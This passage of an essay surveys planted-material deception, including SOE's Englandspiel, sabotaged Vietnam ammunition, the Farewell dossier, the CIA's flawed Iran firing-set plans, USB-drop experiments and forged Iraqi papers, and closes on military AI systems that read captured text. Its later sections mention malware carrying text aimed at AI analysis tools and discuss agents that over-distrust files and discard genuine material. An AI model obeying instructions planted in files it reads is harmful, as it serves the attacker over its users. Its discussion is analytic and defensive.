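The Royal Air Force had its own reasons for doubt. Its aircraft always reached the Dutch dropping grounds without opposition, and the grounds were described as "too bloody perfect". The Germans then fired at the aircraft on their way home, and shot down twelve in less than a year. The air force stopped flying agents to the Netherlands after May 1943.

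Historians usually attribute London's failure to notice the deception to a reluctance to admit failure and to rivalry with MI6. M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, wrote that the agents were victims of sound German police work, "assisted by Anglo-Dutch incompetence in London". Many people in the Netherlands could not believe that incompetence explained so much. They suspected that there was a traitor, or that the agents had been deliberately sacrificed to mislead the Germans about an invasion. Foot's explanation is more widely accepted, and the record of ignored warnings fits it well.

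Late in 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped and reached Switzerland, where they reported the whole affair. By the time they got to London, Giskes had sent a message in another agent's name saying that the two men now worked for the Germans. The British locked them up until after the Normandy landings.

Giskes ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a sarcastic message to the heads of SOE's Dutch section. He complained that they were now trying to do business in the Netherlands without the Germans, who had co-operated with them for so long as their "sole agents".

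### Authority over the air

In both operations the victims judged who was speaking by the channel. A Luftwaffe pilot obeyed a voice because it came over his controller's usual frequency, and SOE sent men to whoever was operating Lauwers's set. Neither message had to persuade its victims of a false enemy plan, as the Mincemeat letters did. The British exploited the same trust in navigation signals with Meacon, a device listed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), which imitated German radio beacons and gave navigators false bearings.

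A pilot had minutes to judge an order and only weak ways to tell whether it was genuine. SOE had days or weeks to think about each drop, and its security check gave the right warning, but nobody in London had to stop the next flight when the check was missing. This kind of check protects people only if there is a fixed response when it is missing.

Both operations also damaged trust in genuine messages. Corona's planners wanted this, and the broadcasts kept some value even after the Germans knew about them, because a crew that has heard one false controller may hesitate to obey a real one. A planted document usually loses its value once the enemy sees through it. After the Englandspiel, the British distrusted the Dutch resistance so much that in September 1944 they ordered their airborne division at Arnhem not to work with it, although the division badly needed the information and communications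 the resistance could have provided.

### A sender who could answer

A planted document cannot be adjusted once the enemy has it, so Montagu had to anticipate every doubt a German might have about Major Martin and address it with evidence such as a ticket stub or a letter from the bank. The false controllers and Giskes could respond to doubts as they arose. When the Germans changed to a woman's voice, the British did too, and when two witnesses escaped, Giskes discredited them before they reached Britain. The false controllers and Giskes also got immediate feedback when a German controller became angry or an aircraft arrived with weapons.

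But a live sender can also be questioned. Marks's garbled message and the exchange of "HH" worked because someone at the other end had to reply, and the reply gave him away. A reader cannot test a sheet of paper or a line of text in a captured file this way. The writer has no chance to reword the text if the first attempt fails, but the reader cannot question him and catch a slip.

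## Sabotaged ammunition, designs and storage media

Someone who plants an object for the enemy to use need do nothing more, whereas Corona's speakers and Giskes's radio operators had to keep answering the enemy for as long as their deceptions ran. In the Vietnam War, American special forces planted cartridges in enemy stores to blow up the rifles that fired them. In the 1980s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), by one insider's account, let Soviet spies acquire technology that would later break down. In 2000 the CIA delivered altered plans for part of a nuclear weapon to an Iranian office in Vienna. Attackers today can leave a USB drive where a stranger will plug it in.

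In each case the damage occurs when the finder uses the item normally. Kress and Hitler had to judge what their enemies intended, but a soldier loading a rifle only has to assume that the cartridge is ordinary. The chain of see, think and do still applies, but the finder has little to think about, and the planter does not have to prompt the action because the finder took the item to use it.

### Project Eldest Son

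The Studies and Observations Group (SOG) ran secret American operations in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Under Project Eldest Son, its Green Berets carried sabotaged rounds on patrol and slipped them into enemy ammunition stores or loaded them into rifles they found near dead enemy soldiers, according to the hunting magazine Field & Stream (2011). They left only one round at a time, so that firing it would destroy all the evidence. Besides rifle cartridges, the Americans sabotaged several hundred heavy machine gun rounds and nearly 2,000 mortar rounds.

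Once weapons began to explode, SOG circulated forged Chinese and North Vietnamese documents about the problem. China supplied much of North Vietnam's ammunition, and the forgers wanted soldiers to blame Chinese workmanship. Grey Dynamics' profile *MACV-SOG* lists munitions contamination under the unit's psychological operations branch, along with fake letters and gifts, which fits a plan to spread distrust better than a plan to kill soldiers.

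A small number of bad rounds could do this. If one cartridge in 10,000 is sabotaged and each man in a company of 100 fires 100 rounds a month, on average one rifle in the company explodes every month. The other 99 men then have reason to worry about their next shot and to believe a rumour about Chinese factories.

The forged papers also had support that the Mincemeat letters lacked, because a soldier who doubted them could look at a burst rifle. The real explosions seemed to confirm the papers, but the same people had arranged both.

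Evidence for the project's effect comes mostly from the American side. According to SOFREP, a website popular with special forces enthusiasts, American troops examined a dead North Vietnamese soldier and his exploded rifle in June 1968. They found nothing blocking the barrel and blamed poor metal or bad ammunition. These troops, who knew nothing of the project, had reached the explanation SOG wanted the enemy to accept. SOFREP says the project's success exceeded all expectations.

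The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered SOG to stop planting sabotaged ammunition in February 1970. The Vietnam Helicopter Pilots Association's *operation ELDEST SON terminated information*, which draws on the book *Green Berets at War*, reports that the rounds had killed mortar crews, jammed machine guns and begun to affect North Vietnamese morale. A bibliography at Clemson University lists SOG's annual command histories, some of them published in sanitised form, and an internal study of July 1970. North Vietnamese records would be a better test, because an order to inspect ammunition or a complaint to Beijing would show distrust more directly than an American estimate of enemy morale. SOG's precaution also made the results hard to count, because a rifle that exploded from sabotage looked much like one that exploded by accident.

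### The Farewell dossier

In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Its field officers were known as Line X. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, who photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the programme. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an article published on the CIA's website, is the main account of what followed. Gus Weiss had worked on technology policy for the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence matters.

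The French code-named Vetrov "Farewell", and President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981. Weiss thought Vetrov had volunteered for ideological reasons. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) adds that a French contact had once helped Vetrov hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials.

Vetrov's job was to evaluate what Line X collected. His documents identified more than 200 of its officers at ten KGB stations, and Weiss learned from them that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it had been asked to get. They also listed the technology it still wanted, so the CIA could choose from Line X's own requests, whereas Montagu had to guess what would interest a German officer in Spain.

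In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the agency supply the missing products itself. They would look genuine when they arrived in the Soviet Union and fail later. Some years earlier, officials at the Department of Commerce had intercepted a computer that Line X was buying through a dummy company and replaced it with sandbags and a rude note. The Soviets lost one computer, but they knew about it as soon as they opened the container. By contrast, a machine that fails after months of use may look badly made or badly maintained, and its owner may go on buying from the same supplier.

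Casey liked the idea, and the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. According to Weiss, the Soviets put doctored computer chips in military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence, an older form of deception.

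Weiss believed the scheme could not fail. If a double agent warned the KGB, its suspicious officers would probably start to reject everything Line X collected, including the genuine items. Corona had kept some of its value after exposure for the same reason. Eldest Son also depended on distrust, but SOG wanted the enemy to distrust his supplier rather than his spies.

Weiss wrote that the programme "had great success, and it was never detected", but he was judging his own proposal and gives no figures or Soviet source for the damage. He cites a magazine, *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, for the programme's existence. It is also unclear how the CIA could have followed the results. The best source would have been Vetrov, whose job was to assess Line X's acquisitions, but he stabbed a KGB colleague to death in a Moscow park around the time of Weiss's meeting with Casey. Investigators discovered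 his spying, and the Soviets executed him in 1983.

A second use of the dossier is easier to verify. The CIA shared the names with allied governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss credits this with the collapse of Line X in Europe. The expulsions must also have closed many of the channels the CIA could use to pass doctored goods.

### The Siberian explosion

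The best-known claim about the Farewell material is that it blew up a Soviet pipeline. The columnist William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in February 2004 that Weiss's campaign of computer sabotage had caused "a huge explosion in Siberia" (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2004). Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, gave a fuller version in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004). By his account, the CIA planted faulty software in the pipeline's control system, and in the summer of 1982 the software caused a blast of about three kilotons that American satellites detected.

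Weiss's own article does not support this. He mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but no pipeline software or explosion. The CIA would have reviewed what he wrote, so secrecy might explain the omission, but he was free to mention the turbines, the chips and the tractor factory. He died in November 2003, before either version appeared, so nobody could ask him about them.

The dates are another difficulty. Weiss put his idea to Casey in January 1982. By that summer, the CIA would have had to produce the faulty software and let the Soviets steal it, and Soviet engineers would have had to install it on a working pipeline and run it without noticing anything wrong. This is possible if the CIA already had suitable software, but it is very fast for an operation that several agencies had to approve.

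Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, denied the story in The Moscow Times in March 2004. He remembered one gas explosion in 1982, near Tobolsk in Siberia in April, and said that bad construction had caused it and that nobody had died. A KGB veteran had reasons to deny an American success, but an April explosion would have left the CIA only three months to carry out the sabotage. Nobody seems to have published a satellite image or seismic record of the blast Reed described.

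The explosion that Safire and Reed described probably did not happen. Weiss's more modest claim about the turbines may still be true, although the evidence for it is his word.

### Operation Merlin

The CIA's attempt to mislead Iran's nuclear scientists is much better documented, because the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) filed many of the CIA's cables as evidence in a criminal trial. The courier was a former Soviet nuclear engineer whom the CIA called Merlin. In January 2015, a jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, one of the officers who had handled Merlin, on charges of leaking the operation to James Risen, a reporter for The New York Times.

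In a May 1997 cable, an officer described the CIA's plan to give Iran a plausible but unworkable Russian design for a firing set, the component that sets off a nuclear weapon's detonators. Iranian scientists would follow the design down "blind alleys", waste time and money, and lose confidence in Russian technology. The CIA would offer drawings because nobody would believe that Merlin could get hold of the device itself.

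The officers also planned to find out whether Iran was trying to build from the drawings. They thought they had a good chance because the drawings used such specific terms and parts. British codebreakers had traced a German warning to Nye's letter in much the same way.

Scientists at an American national laboratory prepared the design with help from a second Russian engineer, who had worked on the original. They then hid multiple faults in it. To test how well the faults were hidden, they gave the plans to other experts at the laboratory without mentioning any sabotage, and asked them to make the device work.

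A cable in May 1998 reported that the experts took the plans for a legitimate Russian system and never suspected tampering. After three months, however, they had found and fixed enough of the faults to get a version working on a laboratory bench. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* reported a scientist's testimony that they had found only a quarter of the faults. He said the work took five months, and the blog emptywheel noted the discrepancy with the cable in *Merlin*.

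The CIA treated the bench success as an advantage. An officer wrote that if the Iranians got that far, they would gain false confidence and spend more on a design that would still fail inside a weapon, and they would probably blame their own inexperience. He added that if they did discover a fault, they could blame it on the Russian designer's bad memory. These are reasonable points about concealment, but they leave open how much the Iranians might learn on the way.

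The laboratory had to certify that the plans would not materially help Iran. Its July 1999 letter did so on the assumption that Iran already understood firing sets and probably had a simple one working. emptywheel objected that the CIA also expected Iran to hire Russian scientists, who would be better at finding the faults. Risen had made a blunter version of this argument in his book *State of War* (2006). AFP's *CIA gave Iran nuclear design in botched plot* (2006) summarises his claim that the errors were so basic that Russian nuclear scientists could easily have corrected them. The laboratory's test confirms that skilled people could repair part of the design, but it does not support "easily", since a team with more than 200 years of combined experience found only some of the faults.

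Anyone who plants a flawed design on an enemy has to give away some accurate information, because the enemy will not believe a design that is obviously worthless.

### The letter and the mailbox

Merlin spent about two years trying to interest Iranian institutions by post, email and advertisement, and received few replies. In November 1999 an Iranian professor came across one of his old emails and asked for more information about him. The CIA decided to address the package to this professor and have Merlin leave it at Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. An Iranian official there, whom the CIA had already chosen as a target, came from the professor's institution.

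Like Montagu, who had ended up asking General Nye to write his own letter, the officers wanted the covering letter to sound like its supposed author. They told Merlin what to say but had him write it in his own words, and one of them admired his "wonderfully cracked English diction". By January 2000 the letter was in its fifth version. In it, Merlin offered the drawings as a free sample and asked for payment for the rest.

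Merlin was an awkward agent. He walked out of a meeting over a disputed $5,000 of his salary, and in Vienna he had trouble finding the mission. He found the office empty on two visits and finally left the package in a locked mailbox outside the door on 3 March. An officer reported this under the heading "Mission accomplished" and argued that Merlin's clumsy search would help if the Iranians heard of it, because it made him look as if he worked for nobody.

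Ten days later the officer in charge asked several CIA offices to look for signs of an Iranian response, according to emptywheel's *What Did David Shedd Know and When Did He Know It* (2015). In early April Merlin reported a strange email, which turned out to be a chain letter. The officers thought it was too soon for Iran to have evaluated the plans. Norman Solomon, who attended the trial, wrote in ZNetwork's *CIA Evidence from Whistleblower Trial Could Tilt Iran Nuclear Talks* that there is no evidence Iran took the bait.

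The Iranians may never have studied the package, may have studied and rejected it, or may have used it without the CIA noticing. "Mission accomplished" meant only that the papers had reached a mailbox. The British had known more than that about the haversack in 1917.

The operation could also mislead people it was not aimed at. A version of Solomon's article in Guernica quotes a warning that hostile intelligence services might plant a "smoking gun" in Iran for IAEA inspectors to find. Inspectors who find a weapon design have to work out whether Iran produced it or received it from someone else, and a planted design makes that harder.

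### Did the courier notice a flaw?

According to Middle East Eye's *'Operation Merlin'*, Risen wrote that Merlin had spotted a flaw in the plans immediately, and the CIA hoped that the trial would refute this. But the cables show that when officers showed him the plans in San Francisco in November 1998, he pointed out that the technical specifications included items missing from the drawings. The officers promised to check, and the laboratory replied that it had left them out on purpose, to suggest a designer who knew that two assemblies were needed but not how to make them.

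Merlin heard this explanation in December and mostly accepted it. The officer who reported the meeting seems to have misunderstood the explanation, because he reported that the assemblies were on the drawings and missing from the parts list, the reverse of what the laboratory had said. Merlin and the second Russian engineer had also questioned some minor details. The officers decided to leave the plans alone unless a serious discrepancy turned up.

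So Merlin found a deliberate gap, which the CIA's story already covered, since he was supposed to be selling the missing parts. These cables don't show that he found any of the hidden faults, which the officers had meant to keep him from suspecting. emptywheel argues that the prosecution exploited the difference between "incomplete" and "flawed" to make his concerns disappear. That is a fair complaint about how the case was presented, but the difference matters because a buyer expects gaps in a free sample, whereas a hidden fault works only if he never finds it.

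Risen also wrote that Merlin's letter warned the Iranians about the flaws. Merlin denied this under oath, according to another post by emptywheel. Merlin's January draft told the Iranians that anyone building the device would need to ask "some practical questions", which he would answer for money. A suspicious reader could take that as a hint, but CIA headquarters had told him to admit that the package was incomplete. He carried a cleaned-up letter and wrote the final version in Vienna, out of his handlers' sight. His denial is therefore the main evidence about what it said, and he had good reason not to admit to undermining the operation.

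### Drives left on a campus

Operation Merlin depended on persuading an Iranian scientist to study a set of drawings, whereas a planted USB drive can work as soon as someone plugs it in and opens a file. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Matthew Tischer, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues measured how often people do this. They left 297 drives around the University of Illinois campus in Urbana-Champaign, in places such as car parks, hallways and classrooms.

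The drives were either plain, attached to keys, attached to keys with a return address, labelled "confidential", or labelled as containing the solutions to a final exam. Each file on them linked to an image on the researchers' server, which recorded a request when somebody opened the file on a computer connected to the internet. The files contained no harmful code.

Finders took 290 of the drives, or 98 per cent, and opened files on at least 135, or 45 per cent, the first within six minutes. The researchers put the success rate of a real attack between those two percentages. Some attacks only require someone to plug in the drive, and the researchers could not detect when someone did so without opening a file.

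The tempting labels made little difference, but people opened files on fewer of the drives that had a return address. Of the finders who gave the researchers a reason, 68 per cent said they had wanted to return the drive, and 18 per cent said they had been curious. The lower rate for drives with a return address supports the first reason, since their finders could return them without looking inside. The answers alone would be weaker evidence, because people caught opening a stranger's files have an obvious motive to say that they were trying to help.

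This makes the attack hard to resist with ordinary care. Kress's staff could read the haversack papers as often as they liked without making things worse, but someone who looks through a found drive for its owner's name is doing what the attacker needs. It is safer to open the drive on an isolated computer, as an army might test captured ammunition by firing it from behind a wall. Even this may fail if the attacker expects it, and some malicious software now contains text meant for the AI tools that analysts use to examine it, as a later section describes.

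Testing a sample can also miss the danger. An army that fired ten rounds from each captured crate would rarely have found the single sabotaged round SOG had put in it.

### The 2008 infection of American military networks

In October 2008 American analysts found a malicious program, known as Agent.btz, on the military's classified and unclassified networks. It spread between computers by copying itself onto removable drives. The Pentagon's effort to remove it, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took about 14 months.

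William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, made the episode public in 2010 in *Defending a New Domain*, an article in Foreign Affairs. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, and that the infection began when someone inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In many retellings, spies had left the drive in the base's car park for someone to find, but Lynn's article does not include this detail.

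Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in December 2011 that investigators thought the most likely source was an American in Afghanistan who had used an infected computer in an internet café and then carried the program into a classified network on his own drive. She also reported that the program had been circulating for months and had turned up on the military computers of another NATO country in June 2008. Some people who had worked on the clean-up told Wired in 2010 that they doubted Lynn's claim about a foreign intelligence agency.

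Nobody has publicly shown that anyone planted the drive. Whoever wrote the program wanted it to spread and may have worked for a government, but a program that copies itself onto every drive it encounters can spread without anyone planting one. A soldier may trust his own drive more than one he finds on the ground because he knows where it came from, but he cannot see what has been added to it since he last used it.

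The Pentagon banned removable drives from its networks in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010. Unlike SOE's security checks, the ban did not rely on anyone noticing that something was wrong.

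## Genuine papers rejected and forgeries accepted

The Pentagon's ban on removable drives shut out harmless drives along with infected ones, and its staff could put up with that for a time. An army that refused all captured papers would lose much more, because most of them are genuine. But fear of a trick can make a reader reject a genuine paper. In *Gift Horses Declined*, a Spectator article, Williams (1955) wrote that readers of histories of the Second World War were puzzled by how reluctantly both sides accepted valuable intelligence that reached them by luck. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, refused to believe reports on the Allied conference at Tehran from a German agent in Turkey. In another case, a stray aircraft brought German attack orders into Belgium.

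### The Mechelen papers

On 10 January 1940 Major Erich Hoenmanns, who commanded a German air base near Münster, lost his way in fog while flying to Cologne. He crossed the Rhine without seeing it, because it was frozen and covered with snow, and crashed in a field in neutral Belgium. His passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, organised supplies for the paratroopers who were to land behind Belgian lines. Reinberger was carrying plans for the attack on Belgium, which Hitler that same day set for 17 January.

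Reinberger borrowed matches from a farmer and was burning the papers behind a hedge when Belgian soldiers caught him. They took him and his pilot to a guardhouse near Mechelen-sur-Meuse and left the charred papers on a table. Reinberger stuffed them into a lit stove, but the officer in charge pulled them out. The Belgians could still make out the general plan of an attack on their country and the Netherlands.

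Both sides suspected the two airmen, according to a 2008 article on HistoryNet. The Germans thought they might be traitors and sent an investigator to question Hoenmanns's wife. The Belgians feared that the papers were fake, and that Germany wanted to provoke them into calling in the British and French, which would have given Germany a pretext to invade.

The crash counted against this theory. The aircraft had narrowly missed an electric cable and lost its wings between two trees, and the Belgians thought it unlikely that anyone had planned that. The papers also matched an earlier warning from Count Galeazzo Ciano, the Italian foreign minister, that Germany would attack around 15 January.

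The Belgians then set a trap. Their interrogator asked Reinberger what was in the plans, to make him think nobody could read what was left of them. On 12 January they let two German attachés visit the airmen and secretly recorded the conversation. When the Belgian officer left the room, the air attaché asked whether Reinberger had managed to burn the papers. Reinberger said he had and told him the whole story of the flight and the fire.

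This convinced the Belgian investigators. If Reinberger had been sent to deliver false papers, he should have told his own general that the Belgians had them, but he told him the opposite. He might have guessed that someone was listening, but then he would have needed to act very well. The Belgians' trick also briefly worked on Berlin. Jodl noted in his diary on 13 January that the dispatch case had "burned for certain".

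That evening the Belgian military attaché in Berlin sent a message. An informant had told him that the aircraft was carrying attack plans and that Germany would now attack the next morning. No newspaper had mentioned captured plans, so the informant was either well placed or part of a hoax. General Izaak Reynders, the Dutch commander-in-chief, distrusted the same source, Colonel Hans Oster, because Oster worked for the Abwehr, whose job included deceiving the enemy. Oster was an opponent of the Nazis and was telling the truth.

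Reynders had already told a Belgian attaché that he did not believe the warnings at all. The Belgians had not told him where their information came from. They gave the French a two-page summary, also without explaining how they had got it, and Colonel Louis Rivet, the head of French military intelligence, was sceptical. The Belgians had good reason to keep the capture secret. But the crash, the stove and the recorded conversation were the best evidence that the papers were genuine, and the Dutch and the French had to judge the contents without that evidence.

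### What the Belgians and the Allies did

General Raoul Van Overstraeten, the Belgian king's military adviser, changed a warning to the army to describe an attack the next morning as "quasi-certain" instead of "probable". The chief of the general staff, Lieutenant General Edouard Van den Bergen, recalled 80,000 soldiers from leave by radio. He also ordered his men to clear the barriers on the French border so that Allied troops could enter quickly. The French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, moved French and British troops up to the frontier.

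Hitler postponed the attack because of the weather. Belgium refused to invite the Allied armies in, and they went back to their positions. Van den Bergen, who had acted without the king's permission, had to resign. He had been right about the papers, but his response looked like a false alarm because the attack did not come when expected.

Opinion elsewhere stayed divided over whether the captured plans were a plant. On 23 January a newspaper report, reproduced in Papers Past's *Invasion of Belgium*, said careful inquiries had ruled this out, but the British ambassador in Brussels still thought they were. By 1 March the Germans had moved two army corps to the border near Aachen, which was consistent with the plans, but another report in Papers Past said these troops might only be relieving units already there.

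Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the Admiralty at the time, recalled in *The Gathering Storm* (1948; put online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019) that people in all three countries concerned argued the papers were probably a plant. He thought this made no sense, because a false warning might lead the Belgians to let the Allied armies in, which was the last thing Germany wanted. The Belgians' theory that Germany wanted a pretext is a weak answer to him, since Germany would have given up a military advantage for a better excuse. Churchill is unreliable on some details. He dated the news to 19 January and wrote that the Belgians had released the major, when they had interned him.

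The papers eventually misled people, although nobody had planned it. Jodl's diary for 13 February records that Hitler now wanted to attack further south, towards Sedan, because he thought the captured papers had convinced the enemy that Germany wanted only the Dutch and Belgian coasts. In May the Germans attacked in Belgium to draw the Allied armies north, while most of their tanks came through the Ardennes and cut those armies off.

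HistoryNet treats the crash as a main cause of the new plan. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser disagrees, because the Germans had been revising the old plan all along and had often postponed the attack. In his view, the decisive change came when General Erich von Manstein's friends brought his ideas to Hitler's attention. Whatever the cause, the papers in Belgian hands no longer described what Germany meant to do. Losing genuine plans could lead Germany to change them, but anyone who dismissed the papers as a plant in January had no reason to consider this. HistoryNet suggests this as one possible reason why the British did not question Gamelin's strategy.

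The Belgian government later used the papers for propaganda. In 1941 its foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, in exile in London, presented them as proof that Germany had planned the invasion long in advance. Sargint reported in *Warned in Time and Did Nothing* that this was the first time anyone had published photographs of them.

### The Allied orders of 1944

Popular accounts of Mincemeat often say that the trick made the Germans too suspicious to believe genuine orders. In one story, two days after the Normandy landings, they found a landing craft in the Vire estuary with papers on the Allies' next objectives, and Hitler dismissed the papers as another Mincemeat. In the other, they found the orders for Operation Market Garden in a glider in September 1944 and refused to believe them. Market Garden was the Allied attempt to seize a series of Dutch bridges, the furthest at Arnhem, with airborne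 troops.

The Normandy story depends on what Hitler was thinking, which only a German record of his words could establish. Even if he ignored the papers, he may have thought they were genuine. He expected a second landing elsewhere, and orders for the troops already ashore in Normandy would not have contradicted that.

At Arnhem, however, the Germans probably believed the captured plans were genuine, since they used them to divert British supplies. According to Battle of Arnhem, a website on the fighting there, Walter Harzer, who commanded an SS armoured division, saw the plans at Field Marshal Walter Model's headquarters. The plans set out the signals for guiding British supply aircraft to their dropping zones. A few days into the battle the Germans held those zones, and the British on the ground could not warn the pilots because their radios worked badly. The Germans gave the signals and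 collected the supplies.

Some German officers may still have doubted the plans in the first hours. According to another page on the Battle of Arnhem, Model had thought landings near Arnhem and Nijmegen unrealistic, and the German command considered Arnhem too far from the front. These views would be enough to explain any early hesitation without Mincemeat.

The dates also count against the claim, since the Germans had dismissed the genuine notebook from the Cádiz crash months before Mincemeat. Von Roenne had wanted few people to know of the letters, so many of the officers who handled captured orders in 1944 may never have heard of them. The Germans may not even have recognised the letters as a plant, because they could have assumed that the Allies had changed their plans. Mincemeat may have influenced individual officers, but if it had made the high command wary, it is odd that the high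 command still trusted Garbo a year later.

### The Baghdad papers

On 25 April 2003, soon after American troops took Baghdad, the American newspaper The Christian Science Monitor published a story, based on six Iraqi documents, alleging that Saddam Hussein's government had paid George Galloway $10 million over 11 years. Galloway, a British member of parliament who opposed Western policy on Iraq, denied ever taking Iraqi money. The newspaper noted at the time that it could not guarantee the documents were authentic. It later investigated its own story in *Galloway papers deemed forgeries*.

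The papers came from an Iraqi general, Salah Abdel Rasool, who said he had taken them from a house used by Saddam's son Qusay. The general was the first to mention Galloway, and when the reporter showed interest, he promised to have the papers within 24 hours. The newspaper did not pay him, but he let the reporter take the papers, along with boxes of others, only after the reporter had paid a neighbour $800 for translations.

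On 11 May the British newspaper The Mail on Sunday reported that papers it had bought from the same general carried crude forgeries of Galloway's signature. The Monitor's editors then began to check their own documents. Two graduate students who read Arabic, one of them Iraqi, found nothing wrong. The printed paper had the right flag for its date, the officials had suitable ranks, and two of the dates matched visits Galloway had made to Iraq. Gerald Richards, a former FBI document examiner, studied the papers under ultraviolet and infrared light and also found no sign of forgery.

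Hassan Mneimneh was the first to find fault with the documents. He ran an archive of some 3.2 million Iraqi documents captured in 1991, and he thought these were "by far the neatest, tidiest" he had seen. Dates supposedly ten years apart were written in almost the same way. The requests had gone from the lowest official to the highest in two or three days, without the usual reference numbers. They also named the recipient of the money, where genuine Iraqi papers used a euphemism and kept the name in another file.

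The editors then sent the papers to Valery Aginsky, an ink chemist. Ink normally finishes ageing within two years, but the ink on the papers dated 1992 and 1993 was still ageing, at the same rate as the ink on the one dated 2003. Aginsky put the probability that they had been written recently at 90 per cent. On 20 June, eight weeks after the original story and 40 days after the Mail on Sunday's report, the newspaper called the papers "almost certainly forgeries" and apologised. In March 2004 it paid Galloway a settlement and endorsed a statement read in court, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Galloway matter settled* reported.

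The ink test convinced the newspaper that the papers were forged, but it worked only because the forger had claimed that some of them were old. If he had dated them all to March 2003, fresh ink would not have been evidence against them. Mneimneh's comparison did not depend on that mistake, but it required a large collection of genuine papers and someone who had spent years reading them.

Galloway asked the British prime minister to investigate who had forged the papers, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The general was negotiating to sell other documents, so the motive may have been money. He also offered papers supposedly showing that six of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had learned to fly in Iraq, a claim likely to interest American buyers.

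Three days before the Monitor's story, The Daily Telegraph in London had published its own allegations, based on papers its reporter had found in the Iraqi foreign ministry. The Washington Times (2003) complained that Galloway and his friends were using the exposed forgeries to discredit the Telegraph's papers, which it called authentic. Mneimneh had gone less far, finding only that copies of two pages were consistent with genuine Iraqi documents. Even a genuine document can contain a false claim. Galloway later won a libel case against the Telegraph, which did not try to prove that he had taken the money.

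### The cost of false alarms

The Monitor's editors had 40 days to check six papers, but an army has to check thousands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army captures 10,000 papers and 2 per cent of them are plants. Its test for forgery catches 90 per cent of plants but also flags 10 per cent of genuine papers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 180 | 20 | 200 |
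| Genuine papers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All papers | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged papers, or about 16 per cent, are plants. The test is still useful, because plants make up 2 per cent of all the papers but only about 0.2 per cent of those that pass. But a staff that threw away every flagged paper would lose more than five genuine ones for each plant it removed. A section of five, like the First Army's in 1944, would need 29 working days to examine the flagged papers at an hour each.

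The same test is more often right when it flags a paper that matters more. Among the 50 decisive papers in the earlier example, it would flag nine of the ten plants and four of the 40 genuine papers, so about 69 per cent of the flagged papers would be plants. A staff short of time should therefore test the decisive papers first.

This assumes that the test is wrong about important papers no more often than about others, which is probably optimistic. People become suspicious when a paper reveals a great deal, as Schilling did at Beersheba. The Mechelen papers drew suspicion partly because they contained an invasion plan.

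### When the reader finds out

A planter can gain from an exposed forgery if the reader then becomes more suspicious of genuine papers, as Weiss expected the KGB to do. Suppose the army in the example discovers a damaging plant and tightens its test, which now catches 95 per cent of plants and flags 20 per cent of genuine papers. The tighter test catches ten more plants than the old one but puts another 980 genuine papers under suspicion. A side that expects to lose real documents could plant a few clumsy forgeries beforehand. At Mechelen, Germany got some of this benefit without planting anything, because Allied officers knew the papers might be a plant.

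An AI agent told to distrust captured text will make the same mistakes, and it can make them on every paper in the archive within hours. In the first example, if the agent leaves suspect papers out of its summaries, the analyst loses 980 genuine papers and may never learn that they existed. The agent can avoid this by including the suspect papers and explaining its doubts.

An agent loses very little by refusing to follow instructions in a captured file, but if it also refuses to believe the file, it loses intelligence whenever the file is genuine. An agent that discards any paper containing a command would throw away much of what an army most wants to capture, including the enemy's orders.

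## Military AI systems that read captured and collected material

The agent in those examples was imaginary, but armed forces already use language models to read intelligence. In the spring of 2026 a chatbot used by an American analyst wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship as nuclear weapons components, and American troops nearly boarded it. How much someone could achieve by planting material for such a system depends on what the system can do. Some only summarise what they read, some recommend a target or a plan to an officer, and developers are designing others to act.

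### Systems that summarise

Military use of these tools predates ChatGPT. In a 2019 Defense Intelligence Agency project called Sable Spear, the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, according to Fortune (2024). Brian Drake, then the agency's director of AI, said nobody could have done this without artificial intelligence. The task resembles Cox's "broad" problem of finding a few useful items in a large amount of material.

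Around the end of 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes his promise that users could "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery". In January 2026 he followed it with an AI Acceleration Strategy, which is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels, according to the announcement memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

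A tool like GenAI.mil produces text, and the person who asked for it decides what to do with it. Under the old procedure, a captured letter went to a trained examiner with a set of categories. If every soldier has a chatbot, the first reader may be whoever has the letter and an account, and that person may be the only one who compares the summary with the original.

### Systems that recommend

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence for American commanders and helps them choose targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the system takes in more than 179 data feeds. By her account, its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after its developers added language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The military maintains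 that commanders always make the final decision.

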